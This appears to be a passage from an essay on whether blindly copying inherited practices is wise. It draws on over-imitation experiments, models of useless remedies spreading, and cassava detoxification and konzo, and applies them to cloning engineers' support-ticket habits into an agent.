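People seem inclined to copy in this way. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* and *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* describe a 2005 experiment in which Horner and Whiten showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, using some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless steps, but children of three and four copied them. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, most zoo visitors, adults as well as children, copied visibly useless steps from a stranger without knowing they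 were in an experiment.

*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that some theorists think this tendency to copy helps people acquire knowledge whose purpose is hidden. The experiments show that people copy, but not that copying helps them, since the extra steps in the box task were useless and the chimpanzees got the reward with less effort.

For Henrich's argument to hold, the habit must also have spread because the people who had it did better than those who didn't, and the conditions in which that happened must still exist.

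### When results didn't select the habit

A practice can become common for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modeled the spread of remedies that people pick up by watching others use them. A useless remedy doesn't end the illness, so patients use it for longer than an effective one, and others have more time to see and copy it.

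Suppose each sick person persuades one other person a month to adopt a remedy while using it. A remedy that cures the illness in a month gains one convert per user. With a useless remedy, the illness might last two months. Even if some users give up early and the average user continues for only 1.3 months, the useless remedy gains 1.3 converts per user. In the model, effective remedies do better if people keep using them after they recover or if the illness keeps coming back.

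A work log can have the same bias. Suppose the engineers in World A chose restarts and fixes equally often for new faults, and repeated their choice each time a fault returned. On average, a fault would need two restarts or 1.1 fixes before it stayed away for 30 days. Restarts would then make up 64% of the log, and a clone would restart 64% of the time, partly because restarts fail more often than fixes.

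Biased reports of results can also keep a bad practice in use. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* gives this explanation for why harmful treatments survived, including bloodletting, which was once part of established medicine.

Even in the cassava example, the habit may not have been selected because it prevents slow poisoning. Mercier and Morin point out in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the most laborious steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent violent sickness. Severe poisoning is easy to notice. Its symptoms typically begin four to six hours after a meal, according to *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour*, a report on cases in Uganda.

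Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on the Tukanoans' method, whether the two days of waiting affect the bread's taste. She replied that waiting gives it a sourdough flavor and a texture that people prefer. The Tukanoans may therefore wait because it makes better bread, and protection from slow poisoning may be a side effect. Mercier and Morin accept that people might instead prefer this bread because they grew up with it. Nobody seems to have settled the question with a taste test elsewhere.

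The answer affects how far the example supports copying experts. If people keep the habit because of an immediate result such as taste, the habit is safe only as long as what tastes good is also safe. Similarly, same-day closure predicts lasting results only in World B.

Selection by results also takes time and a variety of methods. South American societies have relied on bitter cassava for thousands of years, and families or villages with better ways of preparing it could stay healthier and attract imitators. A company with one support team and a ten-year history has had little chance for such selection, and its habits may come from whoever wrote the first manual.

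### When conditions have changed

A habit that once worked can fail in a new place or a bad year. Cassava reached Africa only in the 17th century, without the methods for processing it, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* In one badly affected part of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the recommended method is to soak the roots for three or four nights. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that people often cut this short during droughts or when trade is brisk, and signs of poisoning follow.

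Drought can also make the usual method fail, even when people follow it exactly. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) reports that drought-stressed cassava makes two to four times as much of the poisonous compound. Many villagers in East Africa respond by switching from sun drying to fermentation, which roughly halves the cyanide in the flour. That can still leave twice the normal amount, and outbreaks of konzo, an irreversible paralysis of the legs, have followed.

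Nhassico and colleagues taught women in three Mozambican villages the extra precaution of wetting the flour and spreading it out for a few hours so that the cyanide escapes. In two of the villages, 30% to 40% of households used the method, and in the third even fewer did. In six Congolese villages where earlier projects had taught the same method, 68% to 94% of households used it. The researchers attribute the difference to people in the Congolese area seeing new cases of konzo every year, while new cases had become rare in the Mozambican villages.

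The villages differ in other ways too, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that a log will preserve valuable precautions. People may stop taking a precaution when they no longer see the harm it prevents, even if someone has explained the reason to them. Some of the harm is also easy to miss. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes impaired thinking in children from affected areas who show no sign of paralysis.

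### Deciding whether to keep an unexplained habit

Suppose the ticket log shows that engineers always wait ten minutes before restarting a second server, and nobody remembers why. The wait may protect the database from too many connections at once. It may date from equipment the company has since replaced, or it may never have done anything.

Over 1,000 tickets, the wait takes up about 167 hours of work. If it might prevent one outage over those tickets that would take up 2,000 hours, the company should keep the wait as long as the chance that it works is above $167/2000$, or about 8%. Old records can change the estimate of that chance. The chance is higher if engineers began to wait just after a major outage, and lower if the practice started with a database that no longer exists.

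If the company decides to keep the wait, cloning alone may not preserve it, because an agent that always takes the most likely action would drop a precaution that engineers took on only 20% of similar-looking tickets. The company would have to write the wait into the agent's instructions or enforce it in software. If the company decides to drop the wait, it can start with services where an outage would do little damage, and monitor them for longer than the 30 days it would allow for an ordinary fault.
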